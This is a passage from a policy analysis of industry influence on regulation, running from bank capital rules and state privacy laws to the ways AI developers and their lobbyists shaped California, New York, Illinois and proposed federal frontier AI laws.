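If nobody has built anything, the regulator chooses a standard of 10. Once the leader has spent 8 building to a standard of 6, that spending can't be recovered, so the regulator weighs only future costs and chooses 6. Counting the 8, society's net benefit is 12 instead of 14. The regulator is making the best choice still available, and nobody has bribed or fooled it.

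The strategy depends on how much it costs to switch to the higher standard. Raising the standard from 6 to 10 adds 6 to the benefits, so the regulator would still raise it if switching cost less than 6. A company that has built a factory around the lower standard is in a much stronger position than one that has written a manual, because a factory costs more to change.

Timing also matters, because the leader has no reason to stop at 6 if the regulator can commit to 10 before the leader builds. Lutz and colleagues warn against long delays between a legislature ordering a new standard and the regulator setting it, since a company can use the time to build. If the Commerce Department met the FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline for licensing rules, developers would have little time to do this.

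Early action can also lead to stricter rules. In a model by Denicolo (2008), a company goes beyond the law to show the government that compliance is cheap. Suppose the regulator in the example thinks a standard of 10 is equally likely to cost 12 or 20. At the expected cost of 16, this standard has a net benefit of 10, so the regulator prefers the standard of 6, which has a net benefit of 12. Now suppose a company voluntarily builds to 10, which it would do only if the cost were 12. The regulator learns that the stricter standard has a net benefit of 14 and adopts it. The company profits if its competitors find the new standard harder to meet than it does.

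Denicolo gives DuPont and Arco as examples of companies that exceeded the rules and then asked for stricter ones. But *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion* presents another model, which suggests why few companies may want to do the same. A company that reveals low costs becomes a target for strict enforcement, so it may prefer to do no more than its competitors.

Some evidence suggests that companies act with future rules in mind. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, used membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation and found that companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat grew. They also showed that voluntary cuts can leave some people better off and nobody worse off, because consumers avoid the expense of campaigning for a law. Their data don't show whether the cuts weakened any rule that followed.

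### Amazon and state privacy laws

Companies can influence a law more directly by drafting it. In 2021 Virginia became the second state, after California, to pass a general consumer privacy law. Its chief sponsor, state senator Dave Marsden, said an Amazon lobbyist had written the first draft, according to The Markup's *Tech Industry Groups Are Watering Down Attempts at Privacy Regulation* (2022).

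In a Reuters investigation, Dastin, Kirkham and Kalra used confidential Amazon documents to show how the company had sought support for the Virginia bill, including by increasing its political donations in the state tenfold over the four years before the bill passed. In the documents, staff also claimed credit for killing or weakening privacy protections in more than three dozen bills across 25 states. Staff who write such documents have a reason to exaggerate their successes, so that number is less reliable than Marsden's account of who wrote the Virginia bill.

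The Virginia law lets people see and delete the data a company holds about them and opt out of its sale. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and companies first get 30 days to correct a violation. California's law, passed in 2018 and strengthened by voters in 2020, lets people sue over some data breaches and has a dedicated agency to enforce it.

Most other states followed Virginia. For *Big Tech Is Pushing States to Pass Privacy Laws* (2021), The Markup read bills, committee testimony and lobbying records from more than 20 states and found that 14 had bills using Virginia's framework or a weaker one. *Laboratories of Capture*, a study of seven states by the advocacy group Issue One, describes lobbyists routinely supplying full bills and "technical" amendments that closely resembled the Virginia act.

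In *The State of Privacy* (2024), the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the U.S. PIRG Education Fund graded the fourteen state privacy laws enacted by then. None earned an A, and nearly half failed. Both groups campaign for stronger privacy laws and chose the grading criteria, so the grades mostly measure how far the laws fall short of what the groups want. The differences between the Virginia and California laws are firmer evidence because anyone can check them in the statutes.

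It is well documented that Amazon supplied Virginia's first draft and that similar laws spread. That this left consumers with weaker protection is an inference, because nobody knows what the other states would have passed without the Virginia model. Some might have copied California and others passed nothing. Legislators in Washington State debated a similar bill for several years but never agreed on one, partly because they were divided over letting people sue.

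Maryland has gone further than the model. Its 2024 law shares much of Virginia's structure, but it limits companies to collecting the data they reasonably need to provide what a customer asked for and bans the sale of sensitive data. Starting from an industry draft seems to make a mild law more likely without ruling out a strict one.

Amazon said it would prefer a single federal law to a "patchwork" of state rules, NDTV reported. The law it described would ban selling personal data without consent, which is stricter than Virginia's right to opt out. A company risks little by supporting a strict federal law that Congress is unlikely to pass, so the bills it drafts for states that are ready to act are better evidence of what it wants.

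### Large banks and the Basel rules

The evidence from bank regulation is more detailed because researchers have studied both how the industry influenced a rule and what happened after it took effect. Regulators require banks to hold capital, which is mostly shareholders' money, to absorb losses. Capital costs a bank more than borrowing, so even a small cut in the requirement can be worth billions of dollars to a large bank.

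International bank capital rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers and supervisors. Its first accord, in 1988, required capital equal to 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. A corporate loan counted in full, so a $100 loan needed $8 of capital. The risk categories were crude, and a bank could increase its profits by choosing the riskiest assets in each one. In 1998 the committee announced a review, which became Basel II. One aim was to keep at least as much capital in the banking system as before.

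The result favored the largest banks, which could use their own models to estimate the risk of their loans. An American study predicted that their minimum capital requirements would fall by 15.5% on average. An international study predicted a fall of up to 26.7% for banks using the most advanced models, while banks using the standard method would need 1.7% more capital.

*From failure to failure* (Lall, 2012) uses documents and interviews to reconstruct how this happened. The Institute of International Finance (IIF), a lobby for large American and European banks, began pressing for the use of banks' own models in November 1997, almost a year before the official review. Regulators were doubtful at first. Economists at the Bank of England presented a study that found "significant hurdles", and the committee's first paper discussed the idea in only a few paragraphs.

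But the IIF had close personal links to the committee's members and had already formed a group to advise them on the drafting. By mid-2000 every member had accepted the IIF's view. Small banks and developing countries didn't learn how far the idea had advanced until the second draft appeared in 2001. By then large banks had spent heavily on new systems, and regulators were under pressure to finish. This made the rule hard to change, much as in Lutz and colleagues' model. An official at an association of American community banks told Lall that the approach was "already set in stone".

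The first draft of the capital rules gave top-rated securities made by bundling loans a risk weight of 20%, so a bank would need $1.60 of capital for every $100 it held. After lobbying by the banks that specialized in these securities, the final weight for banks using their own models was 7%, or 56 cents per $100. Highly rated securities of this kind later caused some of the largest losses of the 2008 financial crisis.

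The sequence of events is well documented, but it doesn't prove that early access caused the result. The 1988 categories were crude, and regulators may have decided that models would measure risk better. Lall's best evidence against that explanation is that the committee accepted the models after its members' own studies had found problems with them. He also argues that the banks won through early information rather than size, noting that the five most influential American banks held only 36% of the country's deposits, but that is still a very large share for five companies.

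*The Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues, 2022) used leaked committee votes to compare the positions of regulators from five countries with those of their banks. Regulators were 30% more likely to oppose a proposal if their country's largest banks opposed it. Smaller banks' views had no effect, even where those banks together held more of the market. The pattern was strongest among regulators who had worked for large banks. Because the committee needed unanimous agreement, one country could force a compromise. Members weakened or delayed 11 of the 30 proposals in the study.

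Haselmann and colleagues compared each country's position across many proposals, so the result can't be explained just by some countries opposing everything. Regulators and bankers in the same country might still oppose a rule independently because both think it is bad. The researchers think the influence of large banks is the most likely explanation, but say they can't rule out the others.

### What happened when banks measured their own risk

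Under Basel II, a bank could hold less capital if it estimated its risks as low. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) tested whether this affected banks' estimates.

German supervisors began approving the banks' models in 2007, one group of loans at a time. For a while, two banks could lend to the same company and both estimate its chance of defaulting within a year, with only one bank's capital requirement depending on its estimate. Since the company was the same, differences between borrowers couldn't explain a gap between the estimates.

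The bank with capital at stake reported a chance of default 22% to 29% lower than the other bank did. If the other bank put the chance at 0.38%, the median, this bank would put it at 0.27% to 0.30%. But it charged interest rates that were as high or higher, which suggests that it knew how risky the loan was. The gap was larger for banks short of capital, which had more to gain from a low estimate. Behn and colleagues calculated that banks using their own models would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more, if the requirement had reflected actual defaults.

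Most of the problem came from new loans, where the models had become worse at predicting defaults. The estimates for existing borrowers didn't change significantly when supervisors approved a model, so banks do not seem to have simply lowered their old figures. The decline in accuracy is an example of what economists call Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people have something to gain from it.

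The large banks then increased their lending by about 9% compared with banks that kept the standard method. Behn, Haselmann and Vig wrote in a summary for the Cato Institute that the complex rules had created barriers to entry and subsidized larger banks.

This is the best causal evidence from any of these industries, but it covers only what the rule did once it was in force. The claim that lobbying produced the rule still depends on Lall's reconstruction. The finding is relevant to the state AI laws because they also start from a company's own assessment of its risks. However, a developer in Illinois saves much less by understating a risk than a bank did, because the law doesn't require the developer to set money aside for each risk it reports.

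### Comments on federal rules

Most rules attract less attention than Basel II. U.S. agencies usually have to publish a draft of a proposed rule and consider comments from anyone who sends them. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested who benefits from this process. They studied more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them, recording whether each comment asked for more or less regulation and how the final rule differed from the draft.

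Final rules tended to move in the direction that businesses wanted. Other commenters had no comparable influence, and businesses had more influence when they sent a larger share of the comments. Businesses sent 57% of all comments, while public interest groups sent 6%.

Influence isn't the only possible explanation for this statistical association. Companies may know more about how a rule would work in practice and send more useful comments. An agency might also put a strict requirement in its draft expecting to give it up later. But the study could understate the influence of business, because it doesn't cover lobbying before the draft. The IIF did much of its work before Basel II had a published draft.

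The rules in the study were mostly routine and drew about 50 comments each on average. A rule on frontier AI would attract far more attention from the press and safety groups. The study may be more relevant to later technical guidance, such as a revised list of what an auditor must check, which few people besides the developers and auditors would read.

### Employers and discrimination law

Companies can also change what a law means without lobbying. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but gave employers little guidance on how to comply. Employers responded by writing antidiscrimination policies, setting up complaint procedures and hiring staff to run them. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that judges came to treat these practices as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, whether or not they prevented discrimination.

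Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested the idea in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), using a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges increasingly deferred to employers' procedures. They were most likely to defer when the employee had little power and when the case depended on something hard to observe, such as an employer's motives.

In 1998 the Supreme Court gave some of these practices legal weight. If a supervisor harasses an employee, the employer can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the help available. The defense doesn't apply if the supervisor fired or demoted the employee. A complaint procedure therefore helps an employer in court, and it may help even if employees are afraid to use it.

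Judges' growing deference to employers' procedures is well established, at least in cases where they wrote opinions. Most disputes settle before then and may be quite different. It's harder to show that employees would have had more protection if judges had ignored employers' procedures, since some of those procedures work. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly's *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006) examined 708 American workplaces and found that diversity training did little to increase the number of women and Black employees in management. Making a particular person or committee responsible for progress was more effective.

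Employers copied one another, partly on the advice of personnel managers and lawyers, and judges looking for a workable test used the practices employers had already adopted. None of this required a shared plan. Something similar could happen in Illinois, where the law requires auditors to follow "best practices" and a court may eventually have to decide what those are.

### Philip Morris and federal regulation

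Philip Morris's private reasons for supporting tobacco regulation became public through a 1998 legal settlement with 46 states, in which the company and its main competitors agreed to release internal documents. Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone studied these documents in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (2005).

Philip Morris had long resisted regulation by the Food and Drug Administration, but around 2000 it began to seek it. McDaniel and Malone found that the company was worried about its poor reputation, which was hurting its share price, political influence and employees' morale. Executives hoped that regulation would make the company look responsible and help it in lawsuits. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* traces the company's wider change of tactics in the late 1990s to heavy legal losses and falling public support.

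Philip Morris also saw a chance to help decide technical questions while they were still open. In a 1999 presentation quoted in *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration*, the company called it "desirable to work with regulators" on matters such as which components of smoke were important and how to measure a reduction in harm. The industry was still fighting the FDA in court over whether the agency could regulate tobacco.

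Philip Morris's support for regulation had limits. *Hiding in the Shadows* describes how the company used trade associations and other businesses to oppose Massachusetts rules that would have required it to disclose its cigarettes' ingredients. A company that works through other organizations can oppose a particular rule without doing so under its own name.

Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009. Leading health groups supported the law, as did Philip Morris, which sold about half of the country's cigarettes. Some competitors called the law the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after the company's main brand, because limits on advertising and new products would make it harder for them to catch up. The law stopped the FDA from banning cigarettes or reducing their nicotine to zero. It banned flavored cigarettes except menthol, which it left to the FDA. The agency proposed a menthol ban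 in 2022, and the government withdrew the proposal in January 2025.

The documents are excellent evidence of why Philip Morris supported regulation, but much weaker evidence that its support made the law weaker. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2000 that the FDA had no authority over cigarettes, so the 2009 law was a large increase in regulation. Without the company's support, Congress might have passed a stricter law or none at all. The case shows that a company can have self-interested reasons for supporting a law that health groups also want, as in Yandle's story of the bootleggers and the Baptists.

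### How accountants lost control of auditing

An industry's influence over its own rules can end quickly, even when it looks permanent. For decades after Congress first required financial audits, American accountants largely regulated themselves. Their professional body wrote the auditing standards, and firms reviewed one another's work.

In 2000 SEC chairman Arthur Levitt tried to stop auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audited. Several of the largest accounting firms fought the plan, with help from members of Congress, and the SEC settled for milder limits and more disclosure. That year the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work.

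Enron collapsed in December 2001. In June 2002 WorldCom, a telephone company that Andersen had also audited, admitted that it had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. Five weeks later President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the Senate had passed unanimously. The act created a board to write auditing standards, inspect audit firms and punish misconduct. It also banned most of the consulting work that the firms had defended two years earlier.

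The scandals very likely caused the change, since the same profession had just won a fight over the same issue. But in 2010, once the scandals had faded, Congress permanently exempted the smallest public companies from the act's requirement that an outside auditor check their internal controls.

### How Basel III limited banks' models

The 2008 financial crisis had a similar effect on the Basel rules, though it took much longer. According to Lall, large banks had been able to report capital of 10% of their risk-weighted assets when their shareholders' money was only 2% of their total assets. For example, if a bank's models gave $100 of assets an average risk weight of 20%, its risk-weighted assets would be $20, and $2 of capital would be 10% of that.

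In late 2008, leaders of the G-20, a group of large economies, told the committee to write stricter rules. As economies recovered and the work returned to the committee's technical groups, banks regained some of their influence. The IIF warned in 2010 that raising capital requirements by two percentage points would cut economic output by 3.1% by 2015. In a joint study, the committee and another group of regulators estimated the loss at 0.38% over five years. Members still chose lower requirements than those in the largest reforms under discussion.

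Lall judged Basel III a failure in 2012 because it fell well short of what its drafters had wanted and still relied on banks' models. Even then, it was a success by another measure, since it raised the minimum for the highest-quality capital from 2% of risk-weighted assets to 7%, including a new buffer.

In December 2017, the Basel Committee ruled that a bank can't use its own models to reduce its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard method would give. If the standard method required $100 of capital and the models $60, the bank would need $72.50. The committee also stopped banks from using their own models for shares, and from using the most advanced models for loans to large companies. A separate requirement for capital of at least 3% of total assets, with no adjustment for risk, had been voluntary in the early plans and became binding in 2018.

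The Basel Committee adopted the 72.5% minimum, known as an output floor, even though large banks had opposed it and some regulators had sided with them. Haselmann and colleagues quote Andreas Dombret, the head of bank supervision at Germany's central bank, calling output floors a reasonable approach in 2015 and opposing them a year later.

But the delay was valuable to the banks. The EU began phasing in the floor only in 2025 and will finish in 2030, more than twenty years after the crisis. Models are still an important part of the system. Beyer and Kund's *Severity over quantity* examines the extra capital that European supervisors demand when they find a bank's model inadequate.

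### When early influence lasts

The table compares the cases in which companies tried to shape a later decision by legislators, regulators or judges, or helped shape it through their own practices.

| Case | Who made the later decision | What happened | How good is the evidence of companies' influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State privacy laws | State legislators | Most copied Virginia's mild law | Amazon's authorship is documented; its effect on later laws is inferred |
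| Basel II | Unelected regulators | Large banks needed less capital | Lobbying is documented; its effect is inferred |
| Discrimination law | Judges | Courts gave more weight to employers' procedures | The trend is measured; its effect on employees is inferred |
| Tobacco law, 2009 | Congress | The FDA gained new but limited powers | Motives are documented; the effect on the law is inferred |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 | Congress | Accountants lost control of auditing standards | Earlier lobbying is documented; the scandals probably overcame it |
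| Basel III | Regulators, under pressure from elected leaders | Rules became stricter, with long delays | Lobbying is documented; its effect on the delays is inferred |

Lall expects early influence to matter most when nobody outside a technical body has to approve the result. If well-informed legislators must approve a rule, people who were absent at the start can still block it. The banking cases fit this explanation, but legislators in Virginia passed a bill that a company had drafted. A legislative vote protects the public only if legislators understand the choice and hear from someone besides the industry.

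The two clearest reversals each followed a highly visible disaster. Critics had identified the conflict of interest in auditing before Enron and the weaknesses of banks' models before the financial crisis, but each industry won the argument. Reform came only after the losses, as it had with the McKesson & Robbins fraud.

The cases also aren't a fair sample. Researchers and journalists choose industries where they suspect companies had too much influence, or where a scandal has exposed it. A mild rule that officials quietly improved a few years later is much less likely to attract a book or an investigation. The evidence can therefore show that early influence sometimes lasts, but it can't show how often this happens.

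In 1986, DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, announced its support for international limits while it was working on substitutes. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to cut their use of the main chemicals by half. It also required regular reviews of the science and allowed governments to tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty. In 1990, governments agreed to end production almost completely by 2000.

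DuPont expected to sell the substitutes, so it also stood to profit from a stricter rule. The discovery of a hole in the ozone layer in 1985 had alarmed the public, so the review process was only part of the reason for the stricter rule. But the process let governments act on new evidence when they had the will. The first limits didn't have to be right, because changing them was easier than starting again.

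## How AI developers have shaped successive frontier AI laws

The safety framework that California requires of large frontier developers began as a company policy, which legislators took about two years to turn into law. The duty to hire an outside auditor appeared in a California bill in 2024, was dropped from the California and New York measures that became law in 2025, and returned in Illinois in 2026. Developers influenced both requirements, but did not always weaken them.

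### From company policy to statute

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set capability thresholds, such as the ability to substantially help someone build a biological weapon, and tied stronger safeguards to each one. If its models advanced faster than its safeguards, Anthropic would pause training until the safeguards caught up. OpenAI published a similar document that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024.

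Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, promised governments that they would each publish a framework. The EU Code followed in July 2025, and Governor Newsom signed SB 53 that September. All of these documents call for developers to set risk thresholds and plan safeguards, but they differ on what happens when the safeguards aren't good enough.

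| Document | What a developer must do if it can't control a model's risks | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Pause training | Anthropic |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | In the extreme, not develop or deploy the model | Nobody |
| EU Code, 2025 | Not go ahead until it judges the risks acceptable | The European Commission, through the AI Act |
| SB 53, 2025 | Whatever its own framework says | California's attorney general |

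California made the framework enforceable but left out the rule about stopping. A developer must describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, and must then follow that process. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September hearing, says the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures.

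Legislators had a reason for this choice besides pleasing developers. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models, and SB 53 put some of their recommendations into law. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) calls the approach a response to uncertainty. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own risk management and requires them to disclose evidence about it. That evidence can support stricter rules later.

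Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the three leaders of that expert group, has since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on *Trust but Verify*, is now at OpenAI, and another contributor went to the California office that receives developers' incident reports. These job changes show that a small group of people writes frontier AI policy and moves easily between companies and government. They came after the work, so they aren't evidence that either company influenced it.

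### What developers did with their frameworks

xAI has promised little in its framework. According to Bullock, the company complies with SB 53 by describing its safety practices in brief and general terms. California can't require xAI to match the detail in its competitors' frameworks.

In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause. The law could not have prevented this even if the pledge had been in the framework Anthropic wrote for California, because the company could have removed it by publishing the new version and a justification within 30 days.

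Anthropic more likely withdrew the pledge because of competition than to avoid legal liability, though the timing might suggest the latter. In April 2025, before SB 53 included any framework requirement, OpenAI said it might adjust its own safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's pledge was also part of a policy that the company treats as voluntary, so California could not have fined it for breaking the pledge.

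When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it warned that developers might cut back their safety programs without such a law. Anthropic has since weakened its own pledge to pause, even with SB 53 in force. The law does require Anthropic to keep publishing its risk assessments, which its pledge did not guarantee.

### The audit clause from SB 1047 to Illinois

Under SB 1047, a new state board would have set standards for the annual outside audit. The auditor would have assessed the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff had real authority over compliance, and recommended improvements. The attorney general could have asked for the unredacted records.

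In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models, though smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He didn't criticize the audit in that message, and his expert group later stressed the importance of independent evaluation.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030. The bill's author removed this requirement in amendments that appeared on September 5, 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal among changes made "to address opposition concerns" but doesn't say who raised them. Anthropic endorsed the bill three days after the amendments. The company praised the bill for using disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047, but its letter to the committee doesn't mention audits.

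Sources disagree about whether New York's RAISE Act included an audit requirement when the legislature passed it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says it did, and that the requirement disappeared during months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence". In September 2025, before the governor signed the act, the California committee compared the version the legislature had passed with SB 53. The committee listed differences in incident deadlines, penalties and other provisions, but did not mention an audit requirement. It had just explained that SB 53 had lost its own audit requirement, so it would probably have mentioned one if New York's bill had included it.

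That suggests New York's audit clause was removed before the legislature voted. But the comparison wasn't exhaustive, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says only that the clause didn't survive in the final law. The timing matters because removal after the vote would have been a concession to the governor rather than one made within the legislature. Only the successive printed versions of the bill can settle when the clause was removed.

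Later negotiations weakened New York's penalties. The bill sent to Governor Kathy Hochul allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended law lowered those limits to $1 million and $3 million. New York governors often sign a bill on the condition that legislators amend it afterward, which gives lobbyists another chance to change it after the vote.

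Illinois then enacted the kind of audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. Its auditor examines much the same internal controls as the auditor in SB 1047 would have, and the FRONTIER Act's provision on compliance audits uses similar language.

The main change is in the duties that auditors check. Under SB 1047, an auditor would have checked whether a developer took reasonable care, could shut down its models, and withheld any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In Illinois, the auditor checks the developer's framework, its transparency reports and the truth of its safety statements. The federal compliance audit would cover only the framework. Legislators kept the audit but attached it to weaker duties, except for the largest companies, which would also be checked by licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act.

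### Provisions kept, weakened, dropped and added

The table compares the main provisions with what companies and trade groups are known to have asked for. A match between a request and a change doesn't prove that the request caused the change.

| Provision | What happened | Documented lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Kept in every measure; developers write most of the content | Anthropic supported it |
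| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | In SB 1047; dropped from SB 53 | Meta said the standards for SB 1047's safety tests didn't exist |
| Outside audit | In SB 1047; dropped in California and New York; added in Illinois; kept in the FRONTIER Act | OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois bill; five trade groups objected to it |
| Maximum fine | Cut in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million; cut by 90% in New York; up to $1 million a day in the FRONTIER Act | Trade groups said even $1 million was excessive for a paperwork error |
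| Revenue threshold | Raised in SB 53 from $100 million to $500 million; copied in New York and Illinois | Trade groups wanted rules based on a model's risk, not a company's size |
| Power to change which developers are covered | In SB 53, replaced by an annual report to the legislature | The California committee cites unnamed opponents |
| Incident deadline | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act | Trade groups wanted more flexibility |
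| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Dropped from SB 53 | Trade groups opposed special whistleblower rules for AI |
| Federal rules as a substitute | Allowed in SB 53 and Illinois if at least about as strict | OpenAI asked California to accept federal or EU commitments |

Industry lobbying does not easily explain SB 53's revenue threshold. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet jointly wrote that the bill should not exempt small developers, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, but the amendments exempted more companies. The groups also asked for, but did not get, 60 days to correct a violation before facing a fine.

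The committee noted that dropping contractors from the whistleblower protections meant outside testers and auditors would no longer be protected if they reported a danger. If California later requires audits, the auditors will lack this protection unless the state restores it.

### How the preemption terms changed

The discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 would have displaced any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* expected the clause to affect the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois most. Bullock thought it would reach much further. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court held that a California ban on selling certain meat in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law barred the state from doing. A court could similarly decide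 that a state law on selling chatbots regulated AI development if companies could comply only by changing how they trained their models.

On this reading, the draft would almost certainly have displaced a Texas ban on developing AI with intent to produce child sexual abuse material. Trahan's office also named California's law on disclosing training data, according to Saxena. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter warning that technology companies would use the clause to challenge state laws in court.

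The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, limited preemption to three subjects: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Bullock had recommended a similar approach, displacing state rules only where federal ones replaced them. But the bill dropped the draft's three-year limit on preemption. Broadband Breakfast reported that the federal duties in the draft would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, so the July bill made both preemption and the federal duties permanent.

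The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives is still an uneven exchange, because its duties apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while its preemption clause protects anyone who builds an AI model. The Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Suppose a company used half that much computing to train a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. Unless Congress amended the law, the federal duties would not apply, the department could not extend them to cover the model, and no state could require a safety framework or an audit.

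A state might also argue that its existing law survives because the clause covers only "new substantive obligations." Trahan's office expects the bill to replace existing state laws, and the clause bars states from enforcing such obligations as well as adopting them, but a court would have to decide.

The federal bill would leave states some power. Their attorneys general could choose to receive federal incident reports and verifiers' findings, and could sue developers under the bill. Once the Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, the state's attorney general will be able to seek up to $3 million for a repeated violation. The federal bill would let the same official seek up to $1 million for each day a violation continued, but Illinois legislators could no longer decide what counted as a violation.

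Anthropic's October draft would preempt the same three subjects, according to press reports. Trahan's November outline would instead let more protective state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which laws qualify. The Illinois audit covers more of a developer's duties than the federal compliance audit but doesn't require access to staff. If courts compared whole laws, they would have to decide which difference mattered more. If they compared individual provisions, a developer might have to meet the stricter requirements of each law.

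### When state duties would end and federal ones begin

Preemption under the July text would begin when the bill became law, while several federal duties would start much later. The table shows the timing if Congress enacted the text on July 1, 2027, the Commerce Department took all the time it was allowed, and the department licensed its first verifier as soon as its rules were ready.

| Duty | State law displaced | When the federal duty would apply | Time without either |
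|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | California, New York, Illinois | With the next model release | None |
| Ordinary incident report | California, New York, Illinois | When the department opens a reporting channel, by December 28, 2027 | Up to 180 days |
| Safety framework | California, New York, Illinois | July 1, 2028 | One year |
| Compliance audit | Illinois, from January 1, 2028 | Auditor hired by July 1, 2028 | Six months |
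| Licensed verifier | None | Verifier hired by December 28, 2028 | No state duty to lose |

If, in October 2027, a developer skipped a safety test that its framework promised, it would break neither state frontier law nor the new federal one. It could still be sued under general consumer protection law if it had misled customers. The Commerce Secretary's power to suspend a model in an emergency would take effect immediately, as would the duty to tell law enforcement about incidents that posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

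The delays would be at least this long if the department used its full time. If it issued its licensing rules a year late, the verifiers would start at least a year late too, and states could not fill the gap. In her commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, Khan raised the same concern about displacing state laws before a federal system works.

Congress could avoid the problem by preempting each state duty only when the matching federal duty takes effect. The California and Illinois laws already address it another way, by letting a state agency accept a federal standard as a substitute once that standard is strict enough. The state duty continues until a federal standard can replace it.

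A single national rule could still be worth a temporary gap if state laws imposed very large costs. CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, Broadband Breakfast reported. But about 94% of that is extra tax revenue CCIA expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate also covers all state AI laws, most of which don't concern frontier safety, so it is weak evidence of what the three frontier laws cost.

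### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence who would write the next laws. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections), raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It campaigned for national AI rules in place of state ones. In November 2025 it named its first target, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta prepared to spend $65 million of its own, mostly on state elections.

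In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safety rules and opposes candidates who would block them. Leading the Future, a group on the other side, had raised more than six times that amount in 2025, though Public First Action also sought money from other donors.

OpenAI's political position is harder to summarize. A group funded by Brockman, the company's president, was attacking the sponsor of a state frontier law in the same months that OpenAI began to welcome such laws. His donations were personal, so they shouldn't be treated as company policy. The contrast could reflect disagreement among OpenAI's leaders or a wish to keep several options open.

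The election results don't show that spending secured the outcome the industry wanted. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues, and an NBC exit poll found that more than half of voters said AI and data centers were a major factor in their choice. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia wrote a frontier AI bill that the White House opposed, then unseated a state senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote.

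These results are a poor measure of any group's influence. Many other issues affected the elections, and both sides supported candidates from both parties. Spending can also influence legislation without changing who wins, if other legislators see a campaign against Bores and decide not to sponsor a similar bill. Federal committees don't have to report their spending for the last weeks of the campaign until December 3, so the final totals will be higher than these figures.

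### Other explanations for the changes

Legislators copied most of the wording that the laws share. Bullock found that parts of the federal draft's transparency section came almost word for word from SB 53, and New York and Illinois had used substantially the same provisions. Legislators save time by copying a text that has already passed a governor's review, and OpenAI's strategy of reverse federalism encouraged them to do so. Copying also spreads concessions, as when two other states adopted the revenue threshold that California had raised during a dispute over one bill. But copying can't explain why Illinois added an audit requirement that was missing from the texts it copied.

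A lack of votes is a weak explanation in the states. The California committee approved a broader version of SB 53 10 to 0 before the bill's author narrowed it. Illinois legislators passed their bill overwhelmingly with the audit requirement included.

The threat of a veto fits California better, because Newsom had already rejected one frontier bill. Suppose a sponsor values a bill with an audit at 10 and one without at 7, and thinks the governor is 90% likely to sign the weaker bill. The weaker bill has an expected value of 6.3, so the sponsor should keep the audit only if the governor is more than 63% likely to sign the bill with it. If the governor or public opinion becomes more favorable, the same sponsor will keep the audit. This could explain why California dropped its audit in 2025 and Illinois enacted one in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed officials. However, no public record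 shows that Newsom threatened to veto SB 53 over its audit, and companies can also influence a governor.

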